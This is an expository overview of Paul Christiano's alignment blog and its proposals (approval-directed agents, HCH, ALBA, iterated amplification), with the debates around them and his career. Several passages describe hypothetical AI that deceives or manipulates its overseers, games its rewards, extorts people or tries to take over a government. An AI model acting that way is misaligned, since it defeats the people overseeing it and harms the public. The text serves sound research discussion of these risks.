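# Paul Christiano's ai-alignment.com blog and its role in prosaic alignment

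## The blog, its dates and Christiano's career

*AI Alignment* is a blog by the American computer scientist Paul Christiano about how to build AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Christiano started it on Medium under the title *AI Control*, and later gave it its present name and its own address, ai-alignment.com. The essays span roughly eight years. Their best-known thesis is that researchers should learn to align AI built from existing machine-learning techniques, a project Christiano called prosaic AI alignment. His main proposals for doing this are approval-directed agents, which take whatever action a human supervisor would rate highest, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which copies of each AI system help to train a stronger successor.

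Christiano wrote mostly for people who already worked on AI or worried about its risks. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016), an index page for the early essays, he described them as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems", and many read like working notes. His *Corrigibility* (2017), on AI systems that help people notice and fix their mistakes, opens with a warning that the text is rambling and closes with a postscript on where he and Eliezer Yudkowsky differ. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, were generally more pessimistic than Christiano about aligning the kind of systems engineers were then building, and Christiano argues his side in much of the blog.

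### Alignment and reinforcement learning

The word "alignment" has several meanings in the field, and Christiano's is narrow. In April 2018 he defined an AI as aligned with an operator when the AI is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still count as aligned. If the assistant buys apples because they think the employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but has the right motive. More knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

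Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to have a motive, and one cannot simply infer the motive from what its designers trained it to do. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not try to maximise it. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define. He hoped that further research would produce a sharper concept.

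Other researchers disagreed about which problems the definition should cover. Rohin Shah liked it because it separates motivation from competence and treats motivation as the urgent part. A well-motivated AI could still blunder, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied that some competence problems are urgent too. An AI that sincerely wants to help might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or persuade them with philosophical arguments that are wrong. Dai also thought that MIRI had already used "alignment" in a broader sense. Christiano disputed that history, but conceded that he should not have used a definition to rank research problems, and withdrew a line that had called the excluded problems less urgent. He kept the definition because he wanted a word for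 the motivation problem on its own. A method that "solves alignment" in Christiano's sense would therefore still leave open whether the AI understands human values well, or protects them.

Most of the essays concern systems trained with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a program takes actions and receives a number called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that it earns more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. Most things that people want done have no score, so a person or system has to judge the actions and supply the reward. Christiano calls this judge the overseer.

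Christiano agreed with a commenter that reinforcement learning finds a policy that gets a lot of reward in situations like those in its training, and that such a policy need not be trying to get reward. But he added that nobody knows how to choose rewards that would make a system carry out human wishes, and most of the blog is about that problem.

### When the blog began, and under what name

The earliest essay with a firm date is "Approval-directed agents", from 1 December 2014. When Christiano announced it on a forum for alignment researchers, he explained that he had written it on Medium as an experiment, because readers there could comment on single sentences. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists 41 essays in a copy of the index on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Christiano last edited that copy on 2 February 2016. It includes "Humans consulting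 HCH", then four days old, but not ALBA, an explicit training proposal that he published three weeks later. The index does not date individual essays, so one or two may be older than December 2014, but the blog began before 2016, the year of the essay on prosaic alignment.

Christiano used "AI control" in the blog's first title to mean roughly what he later called alignment. He took the phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* centres on a "control problem". "AI control" now usually means monitoring and restricting an AI that may be misaligned, so that it cannot do much harm. Christiano changed his terms in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" in an email discussion and suggested "alignment". The two were never quite synonyms. The control problem, as Christiano explained it, is how to cope with an AI whose preferences might differ from its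 operator's. Locking the AI in a very secure box would be one way to cope, but it would not count as alignment, which means preventing the difference in the first place.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, funded the early work. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round, and Christiano credited a grant from that programme at the foot of his October 2016 essay on amplification. One of the institute's published project summaries matches the blog closely. It describes a proposal for systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if asked, as a middle way between constant human control and a machine that pursues a goal unsupervised. It also includes the two difficulties that Christiano kept returning to: the AI may predict the operator wrongly, and the operator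 may be unable to judge complicated work without help. The grant cannot have led to the blog's creation, though, because the essay on approval-directed agents came before the programme.

Many readers know the essays from later copies. On 29 October 2018, Christiano began collecting a selection in *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, for people who wanted something more orderly than the blog. Some of the essays were already years old. "Approval-directed agents", for example, was reposted on 22 November 2018, almost four years after it first appeared. Readers who rely on the date at the top of such a copy will get the order of Christiano's ideas badly wrong. The original date is usually at the bottom.

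The copies don't always match the original text either. In 2014 Christiano doubted that an approval-directed agent could be found by black-box search, which tests candidate programs by their behaviour with little understanding of how they work inside. He called such a search worrying, and fortunately unlikely. In a note added later, evidently during 2016, he wrote that he now thought such agents could probably come from powerful black-box search or from gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment that trains neural networks, and that he had made this case his main priority. He changed his mind before he wrote the essay on prosaic alignment, which helps explain the essay.

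The table has the main essays in order of first publication.

| Essay | First published | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Approval-directed agents" | 1 December 2014 | An AI that takes the action its overseer would rate highest may be safer than one that pursues a fixed goal. |
| "Humans consulting HCH" | 29 January 2016 | A person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, gives a precise stand-in for that person's considered judgement. |
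| "ALBA" | 23 February 2016 | Aligned but weaker systems, given more time and copies, could oversee the training of stronger ones. |
| "Capability amplification" | 2 October 2016 | Describing how to improve a weak policy may be easier than describing good behaviour outright. |
| "Prosaic AI alignment" | 19 November 2016 | Human-level AI may need no fundamentally new ideas, so researchers can start on aligning it now. |
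| *Corrigibility* | 10 June 2017 | An AI that helps people correct it will tend to become more correctable, so its first version need not share human values exactly. |
| "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" | 7 April 2018 | Alignment is about what an AI is trying to do, and leaves its competence aside. |
| "Inaccessible information" | June 2020 | Models may know things that people cannot check, and training gives no easy way to make them report these honestly. |
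| "My research methodology" | March 2021 | A good test of an alignment method is whether anyone can tell a plausible story in which it fails. |

The blog's last essays seem to date from December 2022. Several of them address questions that Christiano was then studying at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he had founded. He has continued to write about alignment elsewhere, and in August 2026 he set out his view of the field in a long post on the Alignment Forum.

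### From Berkeley to OpenAI and ARC

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), the staff profile from his time in government. His field was learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, and he completed his doctorate in 2017 with a thesis on online learning that resists manipulation. So he wrote the first five essays in the table as a graduate student. He had also spent three to six months teaching himself practical machine learning, which he later called a useful digression.

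According to Filan's (2021) podcast introduction, Christiano went to OpenAI after his doctorate to do alignment research and eventually ran its language model alignment team. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in a September 2026 announcement that he led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021, which suggests that he held one role throughout. Christiano gave a different account in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held as he was starting ARC in spring 2021. He said he ended up managing the alignment team when his colleague Geoffrey Irving left, and would probably have left OpenAI sooner otherwise. During these years he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from human judgements.

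Christiano said he left OpenAI mainly because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions, and it wasn't the best place for that. Several other people left at about the same time, and Christiano, speaking only for himself, said this was not entirely a coincidence. Many of the colleagues he used to talk to had gone, so he had less to gain by staying. The departures had also disrupted the company's safety work, so it felt like a good time to change who managed his team, though he said this might be a rationalisation.

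Christiano still valued applied work. He said that he had spent so long at OpenAI largely to build a strong team there to apply the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models. He saw a fair chance that people would fail at alignment by doing a poor job under pressure, even if the problem was not especially hard, and he thought that such teams were the best remedy. Jan Leike was leading the team by then, and Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do that kind of research.

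He announced ARC on 26 April 2021, about a month after "My research methodology" described how he planned to work. ARC's theoretical research started from a problem that he and his colleagues named eliciting latent knowledge, which is close to the problem in "Inaccessible information". He also started a group there to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and in December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit, METR. By then he was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and earlier in 2023 he had joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce.

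### Government, and the return to ARC

In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST said he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities relevant to national security, and advise on how to reduce the risks. The month before, VentureBeat had reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign. According to the report, they feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing good by careful calculation, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended him as qualified for some of the institute's assigned tasks.

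The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 but still works at CAISI one day a week. *Paul Christiano*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists both positions. He said that for the next six months he would mainly advance ARC's own research agenda, while Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

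A month later he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and he can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He therefore advises the government on AI while helping to govern one of the largest AI developers. Under the Foundation's published terms, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations is the broader of the two, because testing models was the first duty NIST listed when it hired him.

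## The argument for prosaic AI alignment

Christiano made the case for prosaic AI alignment in an essay of that name on 19 November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a general AI, at human level or above, that engineers build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He argued that they might well build one, that nobody knew how to align it, and that building it would not by itself reveal how. He therefore thought researchers could and should start on the problem at once.

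### What prosaic AGI might look like

Christiano sketched one way prosaic AGI could be built. A large neural network might reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thought. Engineers could connect it to simple mechanisms for memory and attention. Some variant of reinforcement learning might then train the whole system to think at a human level.

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which was enough for his argument. His evidence was mostly historical. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against programs whose designers tried to work out "how to think". He also guessed that someone in 1990, if pressed to describe a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have given the same family of designs a 10–20% chance.

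The word "prosaic" describes the ingredients of the system, not its strength. Christiano was concerned with superhuman systems from the start, though some readers have taken prosaic alignment to mean making today's chatbots behave, or a fallback for a world in which superintelligence never arrives. In an earlier essay, *A possible stance for AI control research*, copied on Arbital, he asked for methods that researchers could test on existing systems and that were "scalable", meaning they would keep working at least as well as AI improved. For example, asking users to judge an agent's behaviour after the fact works while they can understand what the agent did, but it fails the test because it becomes less reliable as the agent outgrows them.

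In that essay, Christiano also answers a historical objection. Critics told him that someone with his attitude a few decades earlier would have worked on controlling expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules, and that little of this work would matter today. Christiano thought the work would still have been a good bet. He considered 10% a pessimistic estimate, for someone judging at the time, of the chance that expert systems would scale far past human level, and he thought even 10% was a lot. If the bet failed, he thought later researchers could easily make up for ten years without work on foundational questions.

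### The autonomous company

Christiano expected engineers would most likely train a superhuman prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning (RL), because other known frameworks would need new ideas to exceed human performance. To show how this could go wrong, he imagined a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a business that software runs without human managers, being rewarded for making a profit.

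A powerful enough DAO might outcompete human firms at making and selling widgets. It might also find that it can raise profits by influencing government policy, or by manipulating and extorting people. At first this need not be a disaster, because the shareholders can collect the profits as long as they control the DAO's hardware and reward signal, and the public can benefit as long as courts and police can enforce the law. But as AI improves, such organisations could become much more powerful than their owners or the police. Nobody knew how to replace "profit" with a reward that represented what the shareholders actually wanted, let alone everyone else's interests.

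People could respond by keeping such systems weak or not letting them act on their own. Christiano thought this might work for a while but would be precarious. If every company agreed to handicap its systems, any one of them could gain an advantage by cheating a little, and the advantage would grow with the power of the technology. A few cheaters might quickly overtake an honest majority. He thought humanity would probably cope, but that the danger would be greater if AI progressed very fast, politics were tense, or many separate groups were developing the technology. He considered even a moderate risk unacceptable because he saw few other ways for humanity to ruin its future permanently.

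Christiano had addressed an objection to this reasoning five days earlier in *Handling destructive technology* (2016). The objection is that AI may not be the last technology that a few reckless people could use to do enormous damage. If the world has to learn to coordinate anyway, solving alignment only delays the need to do so. Christiano agreed, but thought the delay was very valuable.

Christiano later gave Wei Dai a rough model of how much other dangers reduce the value of solving alignment. Let P1 be the probability that the world learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and P2 the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology after AI. If AI were the only danger, solving alignment would be worth 1 − P1, because it would prevent disaster in every case where the world had not learned to coordinate in time. If another danger follows, solving alignment is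 worth only P2 − P1, the probability that the world learns to coordinate between the two. Christiano argued that P2 − P1 is at least half of 1 − P1. If P1 were 20% and P2 were 60%, for example, the value of solving alignment would fall from 80 percentage points to 40. His argument assumes that a world that failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next danger. Dai thought that figure was really high, and Christiano offered little evidence for it beyond the hope that AI itself would help people coordinate.

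### Starting before the details are clear

The alignment proposals that existed in 2016 were research projects that might take a long and unpredictable time. An engineer could write code for an RL system that might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of tuning, but nobody could write comparable code for an aligned system, or even say which experiments to run first.

Christiano thought the arrival of prosaic AGI might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, because engineers would learn which techniques had worked and researchers would have a real system to experiment on. But if researchers had no idea how to proceed beforehand, he expected them to still have none afterward. Many people in machine learning were more relaxed and expected to solve such problems as they came up, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), an interview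 by a group that studies the future of AI.

A sceptic could still say that it is wasteful to start before anyone knows what the system will look like. Christiano answered with a bound. Suppose that the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown technical detail, so that work on the wrong version is worthless. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest version. A researcher who works on that version now has a probability *p* of doing something useful. A researcher who already knew the answer would be certain to work on the right version. Knowing in advance therefore multiplies the expected value of an hour's work by at most

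1 / *p*.

If the most likely of several designs has a probability of 1/4, the speed-up is at most fourfold. It is smaller if some of the work carries over from one design to another. Christiano thought most of it would, because the existing proposals depended only weakly on details such as the exact network or training procedure. The details most likely to matter were major architectural choices, and there were few.

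One reader objected that the formula should use the *least* likely possibility. If a research community divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities, and a design with a probability of 1/20 turns out to be right, knowing this in advance would have let the community put twenty times as much effort into it. Christiano replied that he meant the expected value of the first extra unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design. An unlucky researcher might lose far more. So the bound gives an individual a reason to start early, but it does not protect a whole field from backing the wrong design.

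Another reason was timing. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because many other people would then have time to do the same work. At that ratio, a 10% chance of early AI deserves slightly more attention than a 90% chance of late AI. He presented the factor of ten only as a rule of thumb about diminishing returns.

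### MIRI's case that it cannot be done

The most serious opposition came from MIRI, where several researchers believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought that people would first need to understand intelligence much more deeply, and that building AGI before then would lead to serious trouble.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, tried to lay out the disagreement soon after the essay appeared. Both sides thought that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual failures would not fix the underlying problem. They disagreed about whether researchers could align a "messy" AI, such as one produced by gradient descent, or had to design a "principled" one from a theory of reasoning.

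The principled approach appeals because it gives designers an explanation of what their system does. Taylor's example was minimax, the rule by which a game program picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest reply. People understand why a program that follows minimax makes a given move, since an idealised human player would make it for the same reason. If researchers had a similar account of intelligence in general, they could build an AI that reasoned as an idealised helper would. A neural network comes with no such account. It may learn to predict which mathematical statements are true without its designers learning how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics. MIRI's researchers found it hard to see how anyone could have grounds for trusting a network without such an account.

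Christiano argued that safety researchers are a small minority in AI, so they are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else. If they build aligned systems that cannot use the most effective technology of the day, less careful developers will overtake them. He therefore wanted a way to make aligned systems powerful using the same techniques that make unaligned systems powerful. In discussion with Dai, he said that the extra cost of alignment should ideally grow more slowly than the cost of the AI project.

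Christiano replied to MIRI that nobody had shown the task to be impossible. Showing that would require ruling out every possible solution, and he thought MIRI's arguments came nowhere near doing so. Taylor pointed out that generality also counts against Christiano, who hoped to turn *any* powerful AI technique into an aligned one, when finding a single good system may be far easier. Taylor was still somewhat optimistic about the approach, partly because if it failed, a clear explanation of why would show researchers what to try next.

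Christiano also thought that a proof of infeasibility would be extremely valuable. People would know that they could not catch up on alignment after building AGI and had to rely on coordination. He doubted that AI researchers would seriously consider a different approach to building AI without strong evidence, but thought such evidence might persuade them to try one. In the AI Impacts interview, he said that MIRI's researchers felt the difficulty was already known, and so took other people's disbelief as a sign that nobody could be convinced. He was not yet convinced himself, so other people's doubts did not surprise him. He was also hopeful because, in his experience with algorithms, clean problems usually turn out to be either impossible or solvable with moderate effort, although factoring large numbers was an exception.

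Dai doubted that the research would give such a clear answer. Dai argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody will find a fundamental reason why people cannot build one. Building one may still take much more time and money than building an unaligned AI, for many messy reasons. This is a strong objection to Christiano's plan to learn from failure, because a method that fails only because it is too expensive provides no proof that could persuade the rest of the field.

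In a review of Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy called the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets" and sided mostly with the Poets. The Prosers expect to learn a lot from experiments on increasingly capable systems. Kosoy replied that researchers do not understand how deep learning generalises to situations unlike those in training. Without a theory of this, a method that works in the laboratory may fail in a more powerful system. Kosoy agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought uncertainty was itself a reason to worry, just as an oversight in a rocket's design is much more likely to make it explode than to save fuel.

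Yudkowsky rejected the label of Poet. He did not think theory on paper would work either, and wanted humanity to stop and enhance human intelligence first. Others at MIRI had also moved away from the hope that understanding intelligence would be enough. Nate Soares argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that the insight needed to aim an AI would also make it more capable, and that the big gains in capability would probably come first. *The Problem*, MIRI's later position statement, calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development.

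### The essay ten years later

In August 2026 Christiano reread "Prosaic AI alignment" and called it a good description of 2026. Its forecast about techniques has held up well. He wrote it before the invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, yet those models do combine large networks with attention and RL. But the essay mainly emphasized RL, whereas developers now first train a network to predict huge amounts of text and then use RL. Christiano suspects that the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI will be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

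This progress has not shown that anyone can align such systems. Christiano wrote that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent", and that developers will probably train stronger ones that take unintended actions to succeed at a task or appear to. MIRI's claim of infeasibility is also unproven, since the failures of current methods do not rule out better ones. Christiano still doubts that building powerful AI will reveal how to align it. He thinks nothing conceptually new is needed to get from a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to one that tries to take over the US government. If so, watching the smaller failure may teach researchers little about how to prevent the larger one.

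Christiano did criticize the essay for concentrating too much on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding. He attributed this largely to the essay's scope, but admitted that he had also underrated understanding in 2016. He now thinks that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for the most promising new methods. ARC's research is his own bet on a new method.

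## How approval-directed agents led to iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano began looking for a way to align AI about two years before he wrote "Prosaic AI alignment", and his later methods grew out of his first attempt. Most people who discussed AI safety at the time assumed that a powerful AI would pursue a goal. Its designers would write a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and the AI would take the action with the highest expected score. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano instead described an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

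About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, he compared the two designs more formally:

- A goal-directed agent picks the action *a* that maximises the expected value of *U*(outcome of *a*).
- An approval-directed agent picks the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), which is how good the overseer would judge *a* to be on reflection.

Hugh will usually approve of actions that lead to good outcomes, so the two agents will often behave alike. But Christiano thought *V* would be much easier to define than *U*, which would require people to rank entire futures, perhaps billions of years long. They might need to become far wiser before they could do that. To rate an action well enough, Hugh only needs to know what Arthur knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence. People can make judgements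 like that now, with help from AI assistants, and use the results as training data. Christiano thought this turned a very speculative scheme into "something we could literally build today".

He also expected approval-directed agents to cope better with mistakes. A small error in *U* could produce an agent that works against its users and hides the fact. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will probably do a sloppy job, and people will notice. If Hugh wants Arthur to shut down, Arthur shuts down because Hugh would disapprove of anything else, even if Arthur believes it could be more useful by staying on.

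Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for stopping, so Arthur drives. Christiano proposed that Hugh penalise a fatal crossing far more than needless caution, and approve of crossing only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe.

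A more serious worry was that Arthur might find an action whose description alone would mislead Hugh into approving it. Christiano hoped to prevent this by having Hugh approve each step of Arthur's thinking as well as its actions, since Hugh would presumably object to a search for ways to fool him. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without giving it internal goals, and he said this was probably the most important question to follow up.

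### A stronger overseer

An approval-directed agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good to both him and his human overseer, Hugh, so his decisions are only as good as the judgment of the weaker of the two. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

Hugh does have some advantages, because Arthur only has to predict his ratings. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. He can rate small steps, such as which line of play to explore next, instead of the final move. He can also have help, and in *Approval-directed bootstrapping* Christiano suggested that it come from Arthur. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one smarter still. In practice, Hugh would rate a random sample of Arthur's proposals, consulting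 other copies of Arthur as he did. As Arthur learned from the ratings, Hugh's assistants would improve, and so would the next ratings.

HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of this arrangement. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. He can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. To answer a hard question, Hugh splits it into easier ones, his copies split those again, and the answers pass back up to him. Christiano considered this his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. In a later version, the copies can also send each other messages and share an external memory, so they can build up knowledge that none could acquire alone.

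Nobody can build an infinite tree of people, so Christiano defined versions in which a real prediction algorithm or reinforcement learner replaces the perfect copies. Such a system cannot be more capable than the algorithm inside it. He did not know whether it would be as capable as that algorithm, or whether it would still reflect the person's judgement.

### ALBA and its two lemmas

ALBA turned the idea into a training procedure for known machine-learning techniques. It alternates between fast agents, called A, and slower, more capable ones, called B:

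- B(0) is a human.
- A(n) is a fast agent that developers train on rewards from B(n−1).
- B(n) is A(n) with more time, memory and tools, including copies of itself.

The human trains A(1), which is quick but not very capable. Many copies of A(1) working together for a long time make up B(1), which is smart enough to train A(2). The cycle continues until the learning algorithm, rather than the overseer, limits what the agents can do.

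Christiano's argument that every agent in the series would be aligned rests on two claims, which he called lemmas:

- **Bootstrapping lemma:** if A(n) is aligned, then B(n) is aligned.
- **Oversight lemma:** if B(n−1) is aligned and more capable than A(n), then A(n) is aligned.

The proof would go by induction. The human is aligned by assumption, so A(1) is aligned by the oversight lemma. B(1) is then aligned by the bootstrapping lemma, A(2) by the oversight lemma again, and so on. But each new agent must stay less capable than its overseer, so training loses some of the ability that amplification added.

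Christiano's two claims were less rigorous than the word "lemma" suggests. When he restated them in March 2017, he wrote that neither was formalised yet and that a complete formalisation might be impossible.

He considered the oversight lemma the weakest part of the argument, because an agent may notice things its overseer missed. Suppose A(2) writes a program and knows that one line leaks private data. B(1) is the better programmer, but it doesn't see the leak and gives the program a high reward. Training will then make A(2) more likely to write such programs. The overseer therefore has to know whatever the agent knows about that particular action, as well as being smarter overall.

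Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. He suggested letting the overseer use the agent's internal workings, for example by sharing part of a neural network between the agent and a system trained to explain its behaviour. The overseer could also question the agent in detail about why it acted. Because these checks take a lot of resources, the overseer would make only a few, at random, and penalise deception heavily. This only helps if the checks are good enough to expose deception.

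### From ALBA to IDA

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) keeps ALBA's cycle but doesn't specify how to do either step. Amplification can be any method that uses a weaker system to make a stronger, slower one. Usually, a human directs many copies of the latest AI. Distillation can be any method that trains a fast model to do what the slow system does or approves of, using imitation, rewards or both. Christiano thought this general strategy mattered much more than ALBA, which is one version of it.

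Suppose a client asks an AI assistant whether to sign a supplier's contract. One round might go like this:

1. **Decomposition.** A human splits the question into smaller ones. How much would the client have to pay? What would it cost to cancel? How do the terms compare with last year's?
2. **Answering.** A copy of the current AI answers each question. The human reads the answers, perhaps asks a few more questions, and advises the client to sign only if the supplier lowers the cancellation fee.
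3. **Distillation.** Developers collect many such questions and answers and train a new AI to give the final advice directly.

In the next round, the human can ask which of twenty suppliers to choose, because a copy of the new AI can judge each contract in a single step. OpenAI described its version of the method similarly. People split slightly harder tasks into pieces that the previous AI can already do, and the next AI learns from the solutions to do those tasks without human help. If all goes well, the result is a fully automated system for complicated tasks that nobody could have scored directly.

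If the AI imitated its overseer perfectly, this process would approach HCH. Suppose the first AI is useless and in each round one human consults two copies of the latest AI. After one round, the AI imitates a single person. After two, it imitates a person with two assistants, or three people in all. After *n* rounds, it imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano described AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a working example of the cycle. Its neural network suggests promising moves. In the amplification step, a search procedure uses the network many times to look further ahead, which produces better moves than the network could choose alone. In the distillation step, the program trains the network to predict the result of the search. The next search then starts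 from the improved network. A commenter on the essay thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of Christiano's approach.

He also wanted the method to be cheap enough to compete with ordinary training. The extra cost is roughly

extra training + (share of actions the overseer checks × cost of each check).

In Christiano's example, the extra training adds 10% to the cost. The overseer checks 0.01% of the agent's actions, and each check costs 1,000 times as much as an action. The total overhead is 10% + (0.01% × 1,000) = 20%, which he said he would be happy with. Training a series of agents need not take much longer than training only the last one. If each agent takes a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones add only 25% to the last one's training time.

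Developers could save more by training one agent continuously and letting it help oversee itself, and Christiano thought this was the more practical design. But if the agent ever learned to manipulate its rewards, the manipulated rewards could encourage more manipulation. To avoid this, the human would sometimes have to judge without the agent's help, or with help from an older version of it.

For IDA to reach high ability, amplification must also get past every level below the maximum. If a group of agents can do only what its members could do alone, the process stops improving. Christiano thought that most humans, but not chimpanzees, are above the threshold at which more time and more copies are enough to solve any problem. In 2017 he gave a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents with standard reinforcement learning.

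### How errors compound

The induction is also fragile because it may only show that each agent is *probably* aligned. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that A(1) fails on 0.1% of inputs, and that B(1) needs 100 independent answers from A(1), all of them correct. The chance that B(1) fails is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If A(2) learns from B(1) and inherits that failure rate, the chance that B(2) fails is

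1 − 0.905¹⁰⁰ > 99.9%.

In two rounds, the system has gone from almost always right to almost always wrong. Real systems might do better, because a human who combines the answers could spot some of the mistakes. Christiano acknowledged that the probability of error could grow exponentially through the induction. He responded by requiring amplification to make agents more reliable as well as more capable.

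One way to do this is to have several copies answer each question and take a majority vote. If three copies fail independently 0.1% of the time, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. B(1) then fails about 0.03% of the time, less often than A(1), so the error rate falls from round to round. With these numbers, voting works only if A(1) initially fails less than about 1 time in 300. Voting also helps little if the copies all fail on the same inputs, as copies of one neural network often will.

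To address shared weaknesses, Christiano proposed "security amplification", which means combining agents so that it is harder to find inputs that make the whole system misbehave than inputs that fool one agent. He awarded $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of his approach, for an argument that security amplification would probably be harder than people might think.

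Another remedy is adversarial training, in which the overseer or another AI searches for inputs that make the new agent behave badly, and developers train the agent not to. Christiano also hoped to use tools for inspecting neural networks and mathematical methods for verifying them. If the overseer botches one test in ten, it can run more tests, whereas a single catastrophic action by the agent could be irreversible. Christiano wanted to use this difference to get a guarantee about the agent's worst behaviour from an overseer that does well on average, but he did not have a method for doing so.

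### Armstrong's and Taylor's objections

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted that "aligned" means anything apart from how capable an agent is. He imagined a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A human passes it on to an agent, which passes it on to a stronger one, and so on. Every agent faithfully keeps the same objective, but eventually one is powerful enough to push the world into circumstances nobody had considered, where the reward function no longer has anything to do with happiness, and the result is a disaster.

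Christiano answered that an aligned agent tries its best to do what people want, whatever the situation. If people can see that a reward function would harm their interests, an agent that gives it to a more powerful successor isn't trying its best. Armstrong replied that working out what people really want in exotic circumstances seems to be the core of the problem. Christiano thought an agent could be helpful without working this out. He said he could try his best to help an alien whose mind was nothing like his own, and that this would be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

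I think Christiano's definition survives this objection, but ALBA still needs a solution to the underlying danger. Christiano admitted that a trained system might generalise catastrophically to situations unlike those in its training, and Armstrong said this probably summed up the whole objection. Christiano regarded it as a separate problem, since it could happen even with a perfect reward function.

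Jessica Taylor was more interested in whether anyone could show that ALBA works. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Taylor praised Christiano for attempting the whole alignment problem, but argued that ALBA only applies to systems whose abilities come from learning, so it would not produce a safe equivalent of an AI that relied on logic or search. Analysing amplification would also require a theory of how people with limited time and computing power reason, which researchers didn't have. Christiano had only shown that each part of the scheme was plausible. Taylor thought this was hard to act on, because such arguments rarely come with a model strong enough to prove anything.

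Christiano agreed with much of this. He replied that learning was already the main component of powerful AI and posed the hardest safety problems. He did not expect a formal proof that amplification works, but hoped for an argument based on plausible assumptions supported by very good evidence.

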